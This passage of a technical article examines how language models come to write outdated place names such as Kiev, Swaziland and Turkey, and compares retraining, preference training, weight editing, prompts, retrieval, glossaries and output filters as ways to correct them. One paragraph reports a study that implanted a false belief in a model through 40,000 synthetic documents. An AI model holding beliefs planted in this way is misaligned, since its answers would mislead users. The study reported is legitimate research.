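If place names behave the same way, further training on recent English should move a model from writing Kiev to writing Kyiv, because nearly all large English-language newspapers have switched. It should do much less to make the model write Türkiye, since many of those newspapers still write Turkey. Training on recent Slovak newspapers would reinforce Kyjev.

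### Changing the weight of old text

Developers can also remove old pages or repeat new ones. If $w_t$ is the number of times training uses each page from year $t$, the new name's share of mentions becomes

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t \, n_t \, a_t}{\sum_t w_t \, n_t}$$

where, as before, $n_t$ is the number of mentions and $a_t$ the share that use the new name. Take the invented city from earlier, in the version without a surge of news. It had 1,000 mentions in its first ten years, 50 of them with the new name, and 400 in the next four years, 270 of them with the new name. Using the later pages twice raises the new name's share from 23 to 33 per cent. To reach half, the developer would have to use them more than six times, along with everything else those pages contain.

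Removing old duplicates has the same effect as lowering $w_t$ for the early years. FineWeb's developers found that it can also reduce the quality of the text.

Reweighting by year also cannot raise the new name's share above its highest yearly share, because $S_w$ is an average of the yearly shares. If only 30 per cent of English mentions used Türkiye in the best year, no weighting by date would make it the majority name. A developer could instead favour sources that use the new name, such as UN documents, but that would mean choosing whose usage to follow rather than correcting for age.

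### Attaching dates to documents

Old text does less harm if the model can identify it as old. In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues added a timestamp to each training example so that the model learned to fill in missing words given a date. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) calls this method simple yet effective, and lists later methods that also train models to guess a document's date or to fill in dates removed from its text.

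If training text is labeled with its date, the model learns $P(\text{name} \mid \text{context}, \text{date})$. A 2012 article that mentions Kiev then teaches the model how people wrote in 2012, so the developer doesn't have to delete it. But when the model is in use, someone has to supply a date, or the model has to assume one.

The dates also have to be right. Most crawled pages have no last-modified date, and others have misleading ones, as the State Department's page about Naoero does. Articles quote older documents too, and a single date for the page doesn't show that the quotation is older than the text around it.

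### Rewriting old names

Replacing every old name in the training text looks simpler. One existing list, from *Named Entity Evolution Analysis on Wikipedia* (2017), contains 2,852 name changes for 1,926 places, taken from Wikipedia, each with the old name, the new name and a date. A program could use such a list to change Swaziland to Eswatini in billions of pages.

A program that replaced every old name in the training text with the new one would damage many passages. "In 2018 the king renamed Swaziland Eswatini" would become "In 2018 the king renamed Eswatini Eswatini", which no longer connects the two names. If the program removed the old name everywhere, the model might not understand a user who writes "Swaziland".

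Automatically replacing old names in the training text would falsify quotations. A minister who said "Kiev" in 2015 would be quoted as saying "Kyiv". Rewritten book titles and treaties would no longer match the real ones. A 1990 newspaper article changed to say "Eswatini" would wrongly suggest that the country already had that English name. Simple replacement would also change the Greek region of Macedonia to "North Macedonia" and the bird "turkey" to "Türkiye".

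Restricting the program to articles written after the renaming would solve the problem with the 1990 newspaper, but not with quotations or historical passages in recent articles. To handle those, the program would have to work out how the name is used in each place, which is much harder than looking it up.

A safer approach is to leave the old text alone and add a correction, as European Union law does. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) explains that a published correction to an EU act leaves the original publication unchanged and states what people should read instead. If a training collection includes only the original, someone has to add the correction. For place names, a developer could put a note at the top of an old document, such as "Eswatini was called Swaziland until 2018".

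Developers can also generate new text about the renaming in many wordings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes mixed results from doing this with factual web pages. In a short experiment, the generated text raised the score on a test of factual questions by about 6 percentage points compared with an earlier training collection. Longer runs with much more text did not bring the expected gains, though the report lists the generated text among the main reasons the final model improved. A few hundred extra passages about Naoero might therefore have less effect in a full training run than in a small trial.

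### Set the Clock: training for a chosen year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, made the first systematic attempt to change which year's facts a model gives in its answers. They reasoned that a model has already learned many recent answers, so it needs training to give those answers rather than to learn new facts.

The researchers first built a set of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables with dates in them. The language model GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the answers came from the tables. Every question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and about 96 per cent had an answer that changed after 2019. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found 92.5 per cent correct. They used 10,148 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for the final test, and made sure that no two groups had questions from the same Wikipedia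 page.

The questions gave no date, so the year whose correct answers best matched a model's answers showed which period the model favoured. Each answer received an F1 score from 0 to 100, which measures how far its words overlap with the correct answer's. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

The researchers then tried three ways to move the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, to 2022:

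1. **Prompting:** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five sample questions with answers. This left the weights unchanged.
2. **Fine-tuning for one year:** They trained the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022. They chose questions that it sometimes answered correctly already, because training on unknown facts can encourage a model to make things up.
3. **Adaptive fine-tuning:** For each question, they used the most recent answer the model seemed to know, and trained it to state the year before answering.

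| Method | F1 against 2022 answers | Best F1 against any year since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning for 2022 raised the score by 62 per cent to 27.9, which is still low. The last column barely changed, so the model was choosing newer answers from about the same set of facts. Two control experiments support this. Training on another set of questions moved the model's answers towards 2017, and training on answers from random years did not make them more recent in general. The improvement therefore came from the 2022 answers and not simply from practice at answering questions.

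The same method could also move a model to an earlier year. A model fine-tuned for 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on the answers for 2010 as the original did. Fine-tuning Llama 2 worked best when the target year was 2019, and it worked better for 2010 and 2015 than for 2022 or 2023. The researchers suggest this is because there was too little text about the most recent years. There would also be too little text about a renaming shortly before the cutoff.

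Fine-tuning a model on several thousand questions about champions and office-holders might also lead it to use "Eswatini" instead of "Swaziland", even if none of the questions mention the country. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would probably do little for Türkiye, since "Turkey" is still a normal answer in any recent year. It is also unclear whether a model fine-tuned for 2022 would still answer "Swaziland" to a question about 1990.

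In later work, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained a small OLMo 2 model on sample answers in which they had moved every year forwards or backwards. In all eight versions, the model gave a current year within one year of the target, but its verb tenses matched the target in only one version. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the tenses within six years of the target every time, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 as the current year. A model trained to answer "Eswatini" when asked for the country's name might likewise keep writing "Swaziland" in a list of African countries.

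### Preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. It might seem ideal for names, since developers can label the answer with Kyiv as better and the one with Kiev as worse.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, show how such training can go wrong. They used 8,819 facts that had changed, with the old and new answers to each and the periods when those answers were true. For each fact, they wrote two sentences about the old answer and two about the new one, then generated ten paraphrases of each sentence. They continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on these sentences and on questions made from them.

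They then built 387,287 pairs, with the correct answer as the preferred one and the model's own reply as the rejected one. But after the first stage the model was usually right, so in 85.2 per cent of pairs the rejected answer was also correct and differed only in length or wording. For example, if the preferred answer is "Kyiv" and the model replied "The capital of Ukraine is Kyiv", standard DPO would make the model's reply less probable, including the correct name in it.

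Yamamoto and Kawahara's solution is to reverse those pairs. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether each rejected answer is factually right. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much training has increased the log-probability of the preferred answer in pair $i$ relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ a constant that limits how far the model moves, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the quantity that training reduces is

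$$L_i = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_i) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong} \\ -w \log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_i) & \text{if the rejected answer is right} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong. With $p = 0.148$, the weight $w$ is about 0.174. In 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the preferred answers with a weight of 1, and 852 push it away with a weight of 0.174. Each group has a total weight of about 148, so the pressure on style cancels at the start of training and the pressure on facts remains.

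| Training | New facts | Old facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Continued pretraining, then standard DPO | 0.620 | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| Continued pretraining, then style-debiased DPO | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

The final model gave both the new and old answers for the right periods, as a renaming requires. Most of the gain came from continued pretraining, and standard DPO then undid part of it. The training text also included the old facts, so the high score on them does not show that the model would retain older facts missing from that text. The main results come from one training run, but two other models showed the same pattern.

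Kiev and Kyiv are the same city, so a judge that compares facts could rate an answer with Kiev as correct and different only in style. The method would then reverse the pair and train the model towards Kiev. To prevent this, a developer would have to instruct the judge to treat the place name itself as the fact.

With names, it may be easier to write pairs that differ only in the name, which removes the difference in style. Some pairs should favour the old name, for example in a quotation or a recipe for chicken Kiev. Otherwise the model could learn never to use the old name.

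### Editing one fact: from Swaziland to Eswatini

Knowledge editing tries to replace one fact without retraining the model. Most methods describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For this renaming, the edit might be

$$(\text{Swaziland}, \text{current official name}, \text{Swaziland}) \rightarrow (\text{Swaziland}, \text{current official name}, \text{Eswatini})$$

ROME, a widely used method, first looks for the layer where the model seems to recall the fact. It treats a weight matrix $W$ in that layer as a lookup table that turns a key $k$, the model's representation of Swaziland, into a value $v$ that influences the answer. It then makes a small change to the matrix so that the same key gives a new value, one that makes "Eswatini" likely:

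$$\hat{W} = W + ab^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}k = v_{\text{new}}$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ are chosen for this one edit. A related method, MEMIT, changes several layers and can edit many facts at once.

The direct question usually comes out right. The edit also has to work in questions like these:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What is Swaziland now called? | Eswatini | The edit itself |
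| What is the country with its capital at Mbabane called? | Eswatini | Whether the edit works when the question doesn't name the country |
| What is the capital of the country that used to be Swaziland? | Mbabane | Whether the model can go from the new name to another fact |
| What is a person from Eswatini called in English? | Usually a Swazi | Whether the edit leaves a related word alone |
| What was the country's official English name in 1990? | Swaziland | Whether the old name survives |

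Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this kind of spread on several thousand edits, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. For example, after an edit about the musician Prince, the model should give the same answer about "Prince Roger Nelson". This result is encouraging for Eswatini, which appears alongside Swaziland in most models' training data. Older models may also connect Naoero with Nauru, since Naoero was already the islanders' own name for the country, but probably less reliably, because the name was rare in English text.

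Accuracy was much lower on other questions. With ROME on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it was about 38 per cent on both kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another one, and on facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. An edit to the country's name could therefore damage the model's use of the word Swazi. Whether the word for a country's people should change also varies between countries, since Naoero's government does want a new one.

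Newer methods fail on different kinds of question. In *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit correctly answered every question with an alias on 100 edits, but none that reached the edited subject through another fact, as the Mbabane question does. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for plain fine-tuning, which was right 81 to 89 per cent of the time when the edited fact came last, but only about 30 per cent when the model had to go on from it to another fact, as in the question about the capital. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, did much better on that second kind of question. A developer should therefore test both kinds, whichever method it uses.

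The question about 1990 is the hardest. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, built the collection of changing facts that Yamamoto and Kawahara later used. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and asked about both the current and the earlier answer:

| Method | Current answer, with dates | Earlier answer, with dates |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99% | 2.4% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 2.2% |
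| ROME, editing both answers | 99.95% | 20.3% |
| MEMIT, editing both answers | 86.4% | 30.3% |

ROME and MEMIT overwrite the old answer as if it were a mistake, even when the edit includes dates. Editing the old and new answers together, each with its period, helped, but most answers about the past were still wrong. The scores for these edits aren't directly comparable with Yamamoto and Kawahara's 0.976 for old facts, which came from a newer model and a different procedure. But the gap is large enough to make direct editing a poor choice for a country whose old name appears throughout its history.

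Several researchers have since tried to preserve both answers. *PRISM Edit* (2026) finds that early layers retrieve information about a subject regardless of date and later layers adjust it to the period in the question. It therefore writes one value that the later layers can turn into either answer. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) trains the model on the change, including why the new fact replaced the old one. On Llama 3.1, its method correctly answered 85.3 per cent of questions that combined several facts. The paper also found that older methods caused conflicts even when the model probably already knew the new fact, as is usual with Eswatini.

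Training a model on many documents about a fact seems to work better than editing the fact directly into its weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that all presented a false claim as true. They trained Llama 3.3 on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim when it wrote code or estimated related quantities, and usually defended it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly, did poorly on all these tests.

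The variety of the documents was a main reason for the success. For Eswatini, a developer could include travel pages, trade statistics and school lessons that use the new name in passing, as well as histories that use Swaziland for earlier periods. Without the ordinary web pages and a special tag on the generated documents, the models brought up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. A model trained only on documents about the renaming might likewise explain it to people who asked about something else.

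## Correcting the name when the model is used, and keeping old names where they belong

Most companies that build on someone else's model can't retrain it, but they can change what it reads before it answers or edit the answer afterwards. These methods are cheap and easy to undo, but the company has to apply them again in every conversation.

### Giving the model today's date

If the model has learned both names, a date in the prompt can make the newer one more likely, as it did in most of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues tested. A date can't supply a name that was missing from the training text.

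Some services add the date automatically. Anthropic's chat apps do, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts in those apps do not apply to developers who use Claude through the company's programming interface (API). In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) used OpenAI's API to give GPT-5 a single instruction, to speak French, and then asked for the date. The model gave the right date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied it even for API requests.

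A date hidden in the prompt can interfere with an instruction to write as if it were another date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes telling several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February. The same problem might affect someone who wanted a model to write as if it were 2017, when Swaziland was still the official name.

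A date adds only a few tokens to the prompt, but it can raise the price of other tokens. Providers often charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because they can reuse the calculations for that part. In *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, another developer reports losing this discount after adding the time, to the second, to the date line. Replacing the exact time with "Evening" solved the problem. For place names, the month is precise enough.

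Phan and Nguyen got better results with the date in the question than in the system prompt, so a developer could have a program add the date to each question. But the program would then also add "As of December 2026" to questions about 1970, which could push the model towards the new name where the old one belongs.

### Telling the model which name to use

A naming instruction is more direct, and it can work for a name the model never learned. "Write Eswatini, not Swaziland" is short, but a model that followed it literally would also change quotations and book titles. A safer instruction includes the exceptions:

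> Write Eswatini for the present-day country. Keep Swaziland in quotations, titles and the names of laws, and in descriptions of events before 19 April 2018. If a text covers both periods, explain the change once.

That is roughly 50 tokens. Two hundred such rules would add about 10,000 tokens to every conversation, and nearly all the rules would be irrelevant to any one user. A program could instead add a rule only when the user's message mentions the place, but it would miss places that only the model mentions, for example in a list of African monarchies.

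For a renaming after the model's cutoff, the prompt also has to state what happened. Anthropic already does this for other news in the prompt published in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English. The prompt includes a notice about US export controls that led the company to suspend two models in June 2026. The notice contains the dates, a link, a statement that the events came after the training cutoff, and a request that Claude check for newer information when it can search. A notice about Naoero could include the same kinds of information, along with the word dei-Naoero and the code NRO.

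Such a notice can be temporary. Willison describes a line in the prompt for Claude 4.6 stating that Donald Trump was the current president. Without it, the model would deny this, because its training text ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Similarly, a model that has learned Naoero only as the islanders' own name for Nauru might wrongly correct a user who calls it the official English name.

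Models can also fail to use information in the prompt, as older models in Lepori and colleagues' experiment often did once the prompt contained unrelated text. A developer should therefore test the instruction in long conversations as well as short ones.

Users may want a different name from the one the developer requires. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives an example in which a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The recommended answer gives the distance in kilometres and briefly mentions that the assistant can't use miles. By analogy, if a travel company's chatbot has to write Türkiye and a user asks it to write Turkey, it should keep writing Türkiye and say that it can't switch.

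### Retrieval

Retrieval can supply a name adopted after the model's training cutoff, along with a source that the user can check. It takes longer than giving the model an instruction, and a few web pages can add thousands of tokens.

The pages may use the old name. Some predate the renaming, and others follow a style guide that keeps the old name, as AP's reports on Turkey do. A search for "Nauru" will tend to find older pages, while a search for "Naoero" will find newer ones, but probably few about phosphate mining or the country's history, because most of that text dates from before 2026. It is better to search for both names and tell the model which one to write. Otherwise it may read nine pages that use Nauru and one that uses Naoero, and write Nauru.

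Preferring recent pages helps only partly. After the government announced Nauru's new name, Media Azi published pages denying the change, while the State Department's page with the new name is still dated 2024. Adding dates to the passages barely helped the small models in Phan and Nguyen's test.

A developer could avoid much of this by looking names up in a table instead of leaving the model to infer them from articles. Each row would need the old name, the new name, the language, the date of the change and any exceptions. Existing place-name databases are only a partial substitute. Wijegunarathna and colleagues report that users can search the World Historical Gazetteer by date, but that most widely used gazetteers have no common standard for their content. The earlier Alexandria Digital Library project designed a standard that could record alternative names and time periods, but many records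 in its own gazetteer lacked much of that detail. Building the table by hand would be a small job for countries alone, but a very large one for cities and streets.

### Glossaries in translation systems

After its 2022 test of translation engines, Intento advised its customers to use glossaries to get "Kyiv" rather than wait for the engines to improve. A glossary pairs a term in one language with the required term in another, such as Київ with Kyiv.

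Some systems force the required term into the translation, which guarantees the spelling but can break the grammar in languages where names change their endings. "In Kyiv" is Kijivā in Latvian, so a system that always inserted Kijiva would often be wrong. Other systems only suggest the term and let the model fit it into the sentence. That allows the right ending, but the model can use a different name, as Bergmanis and Pinnis found with the Lithuanian name for Lviv.

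A glossary can also miss names that are inflected in the source language. In Russian, the city is Киев but "in Kyiv" is "в Киеве", so a glossary that matches only the whole word Киев would miss the second form.

Glossaries also take more work than they seem to. Translating six place names from each of ten languages into every other requires 6 × 10 × 9 = 540 entries, not counting inflected forms. An ordinary glossary doesn't record when each name applies, so if it turns Киев into Kyiv in a news report, it will do the same in a Soviet order from 1943, where some translators would prefer Kiev.

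### Find-and-replace on the output

The crudest method is to have a program change Swaziland to Eswatini in the model's answer before the user sees it. This takes almost no computation and catches every exact match, but it can't distinguish correct uses of the old name from outdated ones.

Suppose that a set of answers contains the old name $m$ times and that a share $r$ of those uses are correct. Leaving the text alone gives $(1-r)m$ errors. Replacing every use gives $rm$ errors. Replacement therefore reduces the number of errors only if

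$$r < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A poor model might write Kiev 100 times, with only 10 of those in quotations, recipes or other places where the old name belongs. A filter that changes every Kiev to Kyiv would cut its errors from 90 to 10. A better model might write Kiev 20 times, 16 of them correctly, and the same filter would raise its errors from 4 to 16. So a filter that helps with one model can do harm after the developer switches to a better one. The new errors may also be worse, because an altered quotation is more serious than an outdated spelling.

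There are mechanical problems too:

- Replacing "Macedonia" produces "North North Macedonia" wherever the model had already written the new name.
- Replacing "Nauru" inside longer words turns Nauruan into Naoeroan, which is neither the old word nor the new one.
- Changing a name inside a web address or a piece of code can stop it from working.
- Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, and "Swaziland" may arrive in pieces, so the program has to hold back a little text.

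A program that flags old names instead of replacing them avoids most of this. A person or a second model can then keep or replace each one, but this requires another pass over the text.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The published rules that come closest to the subject are about objectivity and loaded language, and they don't mention renamed places.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models, on sensitive topics, to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". The exception for quotations would let a model keep an old place name when quoting a text that uses it. The rule is harder to apply to the choice between "Kyiv" and "Kiev", because people who object to either spelling consider that spelling subjective. Developers and users can generally override the rule.

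OpenAI also asks its models to give the same facts however the user phrases the question. A user who writes Kiev should therefore get the same account of the war as one who writes Kyiv. The rule doesn't settle whether the model should also copy the user's spelling.

OpenAI later revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises, among other changes, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Why has Swaziland never changed its name?" falsely assumes that the country has kept its name. A helpful answer to "What is the capital of Swaziland?" would also mention the new name, even though that question has no false premise.

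Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's main description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, explains why there might be no rule for a case like this. Anthropic generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", since rules can't anticipate every situation. It accepts that judgement is less predictable, which is a real drawback for place names because the same model could use different names in two answers. In its guidance on political even-handedness, Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral rather than politically loaded terminology where possible. That would rule out an insulting name for a country, but it gives less help in choosing between Turkey and Türkiye.

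The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, has no rule on place names. It has a slot for the current date and gives the end of May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude's reliable knowledge. Anthropic asks Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" and to point out where its knowledge could be out of date.

In Nauru, for example, parliament had approved the name Naoero by the end of May 2026, but news outlets were reporting that a referendum would follow. If Claude followed the instruction in a chat without web search, it would give Nauru as the last official name it knew, mention the vote, and suggest checking whether the change had taken effect. If the user said the change was now official, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it. This is cautious and reasonable, but less useful than a one-line notice with the answer.

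Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives nearly the same instruction, with a knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2026. President Adeang introduced the amendment on 29 January, so that model's training data may contain nothing about it. Little would then prompt the model to warn the user, because countries seldom change their names. A general warning about outdated knowledge works better for presidents and prime ministers, because people expect officeholders to change.

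None of this shows that either company lacks a policy on renamings. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidelines on particular issues. It also publishes only one version of each current model's core system prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

### Which authority to follow

A developer who writes a naming rule has to take the names from somewhere. In English, the main candidates give these answers:

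| Authority | Turkey or Türkiye | Czechia or the Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| UN Statistics Division's list | Türkiye | Czechia |
| ISO 3166 | Türkiye | Czechia |
| Unicode locale data | Türkiye | Czechia |
| U.S. Board on Geographic Names | Türkiye, with Turkey as a conventional name | Czechia as the short form, the Czech Republic as the long form |
| AP | Turkey | Either |
| Common usage | Probably still Turkey | Both are common |
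| The user's own wording | Whichever the user wrote | Whichever the user wrote |

The UN's names are easy to find and exist in several languages. But "follow the UN" is an incomplete rule, because the UN's website and its statistical list disagreed about Naoero in August 2026. Following the UN also means accepting almost any name that a government requests.

ISO and Unicode are convenient because software already uses them. According to PolGeoNow (2024), a news site about borders and country names, many apps and websites take their default list of countries from ISO, which adopted Türkiye on 11 July 2022. Unicode's Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR) supplies country names in many languages to phones, browsers and programming languages. It changed the country's English name in version 43 (2023).

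Other software followed at different times. Sato, in *Display name for region TR*, proposed adding Türkiye to the Java programming language before version 43 came out, so that older Java releases could have it too. Yang (2023) asked the time-zone mailing list that September to rename "Turkey Time". In January 2024, Fabian (2024), in *Sync with CLDR*, was still asking for the change in glibc, a core library of most Linux systems. A developer who relied on "the standard list" could therefore get either name, depending on which software was installed and how old it was.

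Fabian's request also shows that the change was far from universal across languages. It lists the CLDR language files that use Türkiye as the main name, including English, Filipino and Turkish but not German or French. CLDR is therefore a better source than a single English list for a model that answers in many languages.

A national naming board can allow an old name in some uses but not others. The American board's exception for Turkey lets the State Department use the old name on maps, according to Michigan Public's *The State Department will begin spelling Turkey as Türkiye*. The department also kept the old pronunciation. A voice assistant could likewise show "Türkiye" on the screen while saying "Turkey". But a company in India or Kenya has no particular reason to adopt an American board's rules.

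For ordinary English prose, a press style guide is probably the best starting point. Its editors have weighed official requests against what readers understand, and they publish their exceptions. But AP writes for a largely American audience, covers only English, and can be slow to adopt new names. Measuring common usage avoids depending on one organization, but the earlier Google counts for Kyiv show how unreliable such measurements can be.

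Copying the user's wording works well where both names are acceptable. A user who writes either Turkey or Türkiye should get the same name back, without an unrequested correction. It works badly for Swaziland, because the user may not know the name has changed, and repeating it would seem to confirm that it is current.

An English-language chatbot could reasonably combine these choices by giving the official name when someone asks for it or needs it for a form, using the user's choice when both names are accepted, and otherwise following a named style guide. A database should store the country code and look up the name only when displaying it, so that a later renaming requires only one correction.

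### When the old name is right

Whichever authority a developer follows, the old name should stay in several kinds of text.

When a model quotes someone, it should keep the place name that person said or wrote. If readers might not recognize the name, the model can add the new one in square brackets. If a Russian speaker said Киев, a translator can write Kyiv without misquoting them, because the speaker did not choose an English spelling.

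Books, films and pieces of music keep their published titles. The last movement of Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition* is still usually called "The Great Gate of Kiev" in English.

Some fixed expressions keep the old name. Associated Press style retains the old spelling in "chicken Kiev", and "Turkey red" is still the name of a dye.

An old treaty or contract keeps its wording when a place is renamed. A model that summarizes one can use the present name in its own sentences, but should cite the document by its original title so readers can find it. Naoero's amendment likewise does not change the wording of older laws.

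Events before the change are the hardest category, because the right name depends on what changed. Swaziland was the country's official English name in 1968, so a history of that year should use it. Turkey is less clear, because Turks already called their country Türkiye when it joined NATO in 1952, and only the official English name has changed since. "Turkey" matches the English of the time, but "Türkiye" isn't a factual mistake. Careful editors disagree about how to spell Kyiv when writing about 1943, so a developer should choose one spelling and use it consistently.

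### A worked example: Swaziland in 1968 and today

Suppose a user asks for a few sentences on Swaziland's independence in 1968 and the country today. The first column below shows an invented answer from a model that uses the old name throughout. The second shows the same answer after a program replaces every "Swaziland" with "Eswatini".

| First draft | After blind replacement | Careful version |
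|---|---|---|
| Swaziland became independent from Britain on 6 September 1968. | Eswatini became independent from Britain on 6 September 1968. | Swaziland became independent from Britain on 6 September 1968. |
| The British Parliament had passed the Swaziland Independence Act that year. | The British Parliament had passed the Eswatini Independence Act that year. | The British Parliament had passed the Swaziland Independence Act that year. |
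| The country was officially called Swaziland until April 2018. | The country was officially called Eswatini until April 2018. | The country kept that name until April 2018, when King Mswati III renamed it Eswatini. |
| Today Swaziland borders South Africa and Mozambique. | Today Eswatini borders South Africa and Mozambique. | Today Eswatini borders South Africa and Mozambique. |

The first draft has one outdated name, in the last sentence. Replacement corrects it but introduces an error in each of the other three sentences. The first now uses a name that the country did not officially use in English in 1968, though many editors would let that pass. The second now cites a law that does not exist. The third is now false and has lost the only information that would have helped a reader connect the two names. In the terms used earlier, $r$ is 3/4, so replacement takes the answer from one error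 to three.

The careful version changes names when the country did and explains why. The longer instruction about Eswatini given earlier should produce something close to it. In a shorter answer without room for the history, "Swaziland, now Eswatini, became independent in 1968" serves the same purpose.
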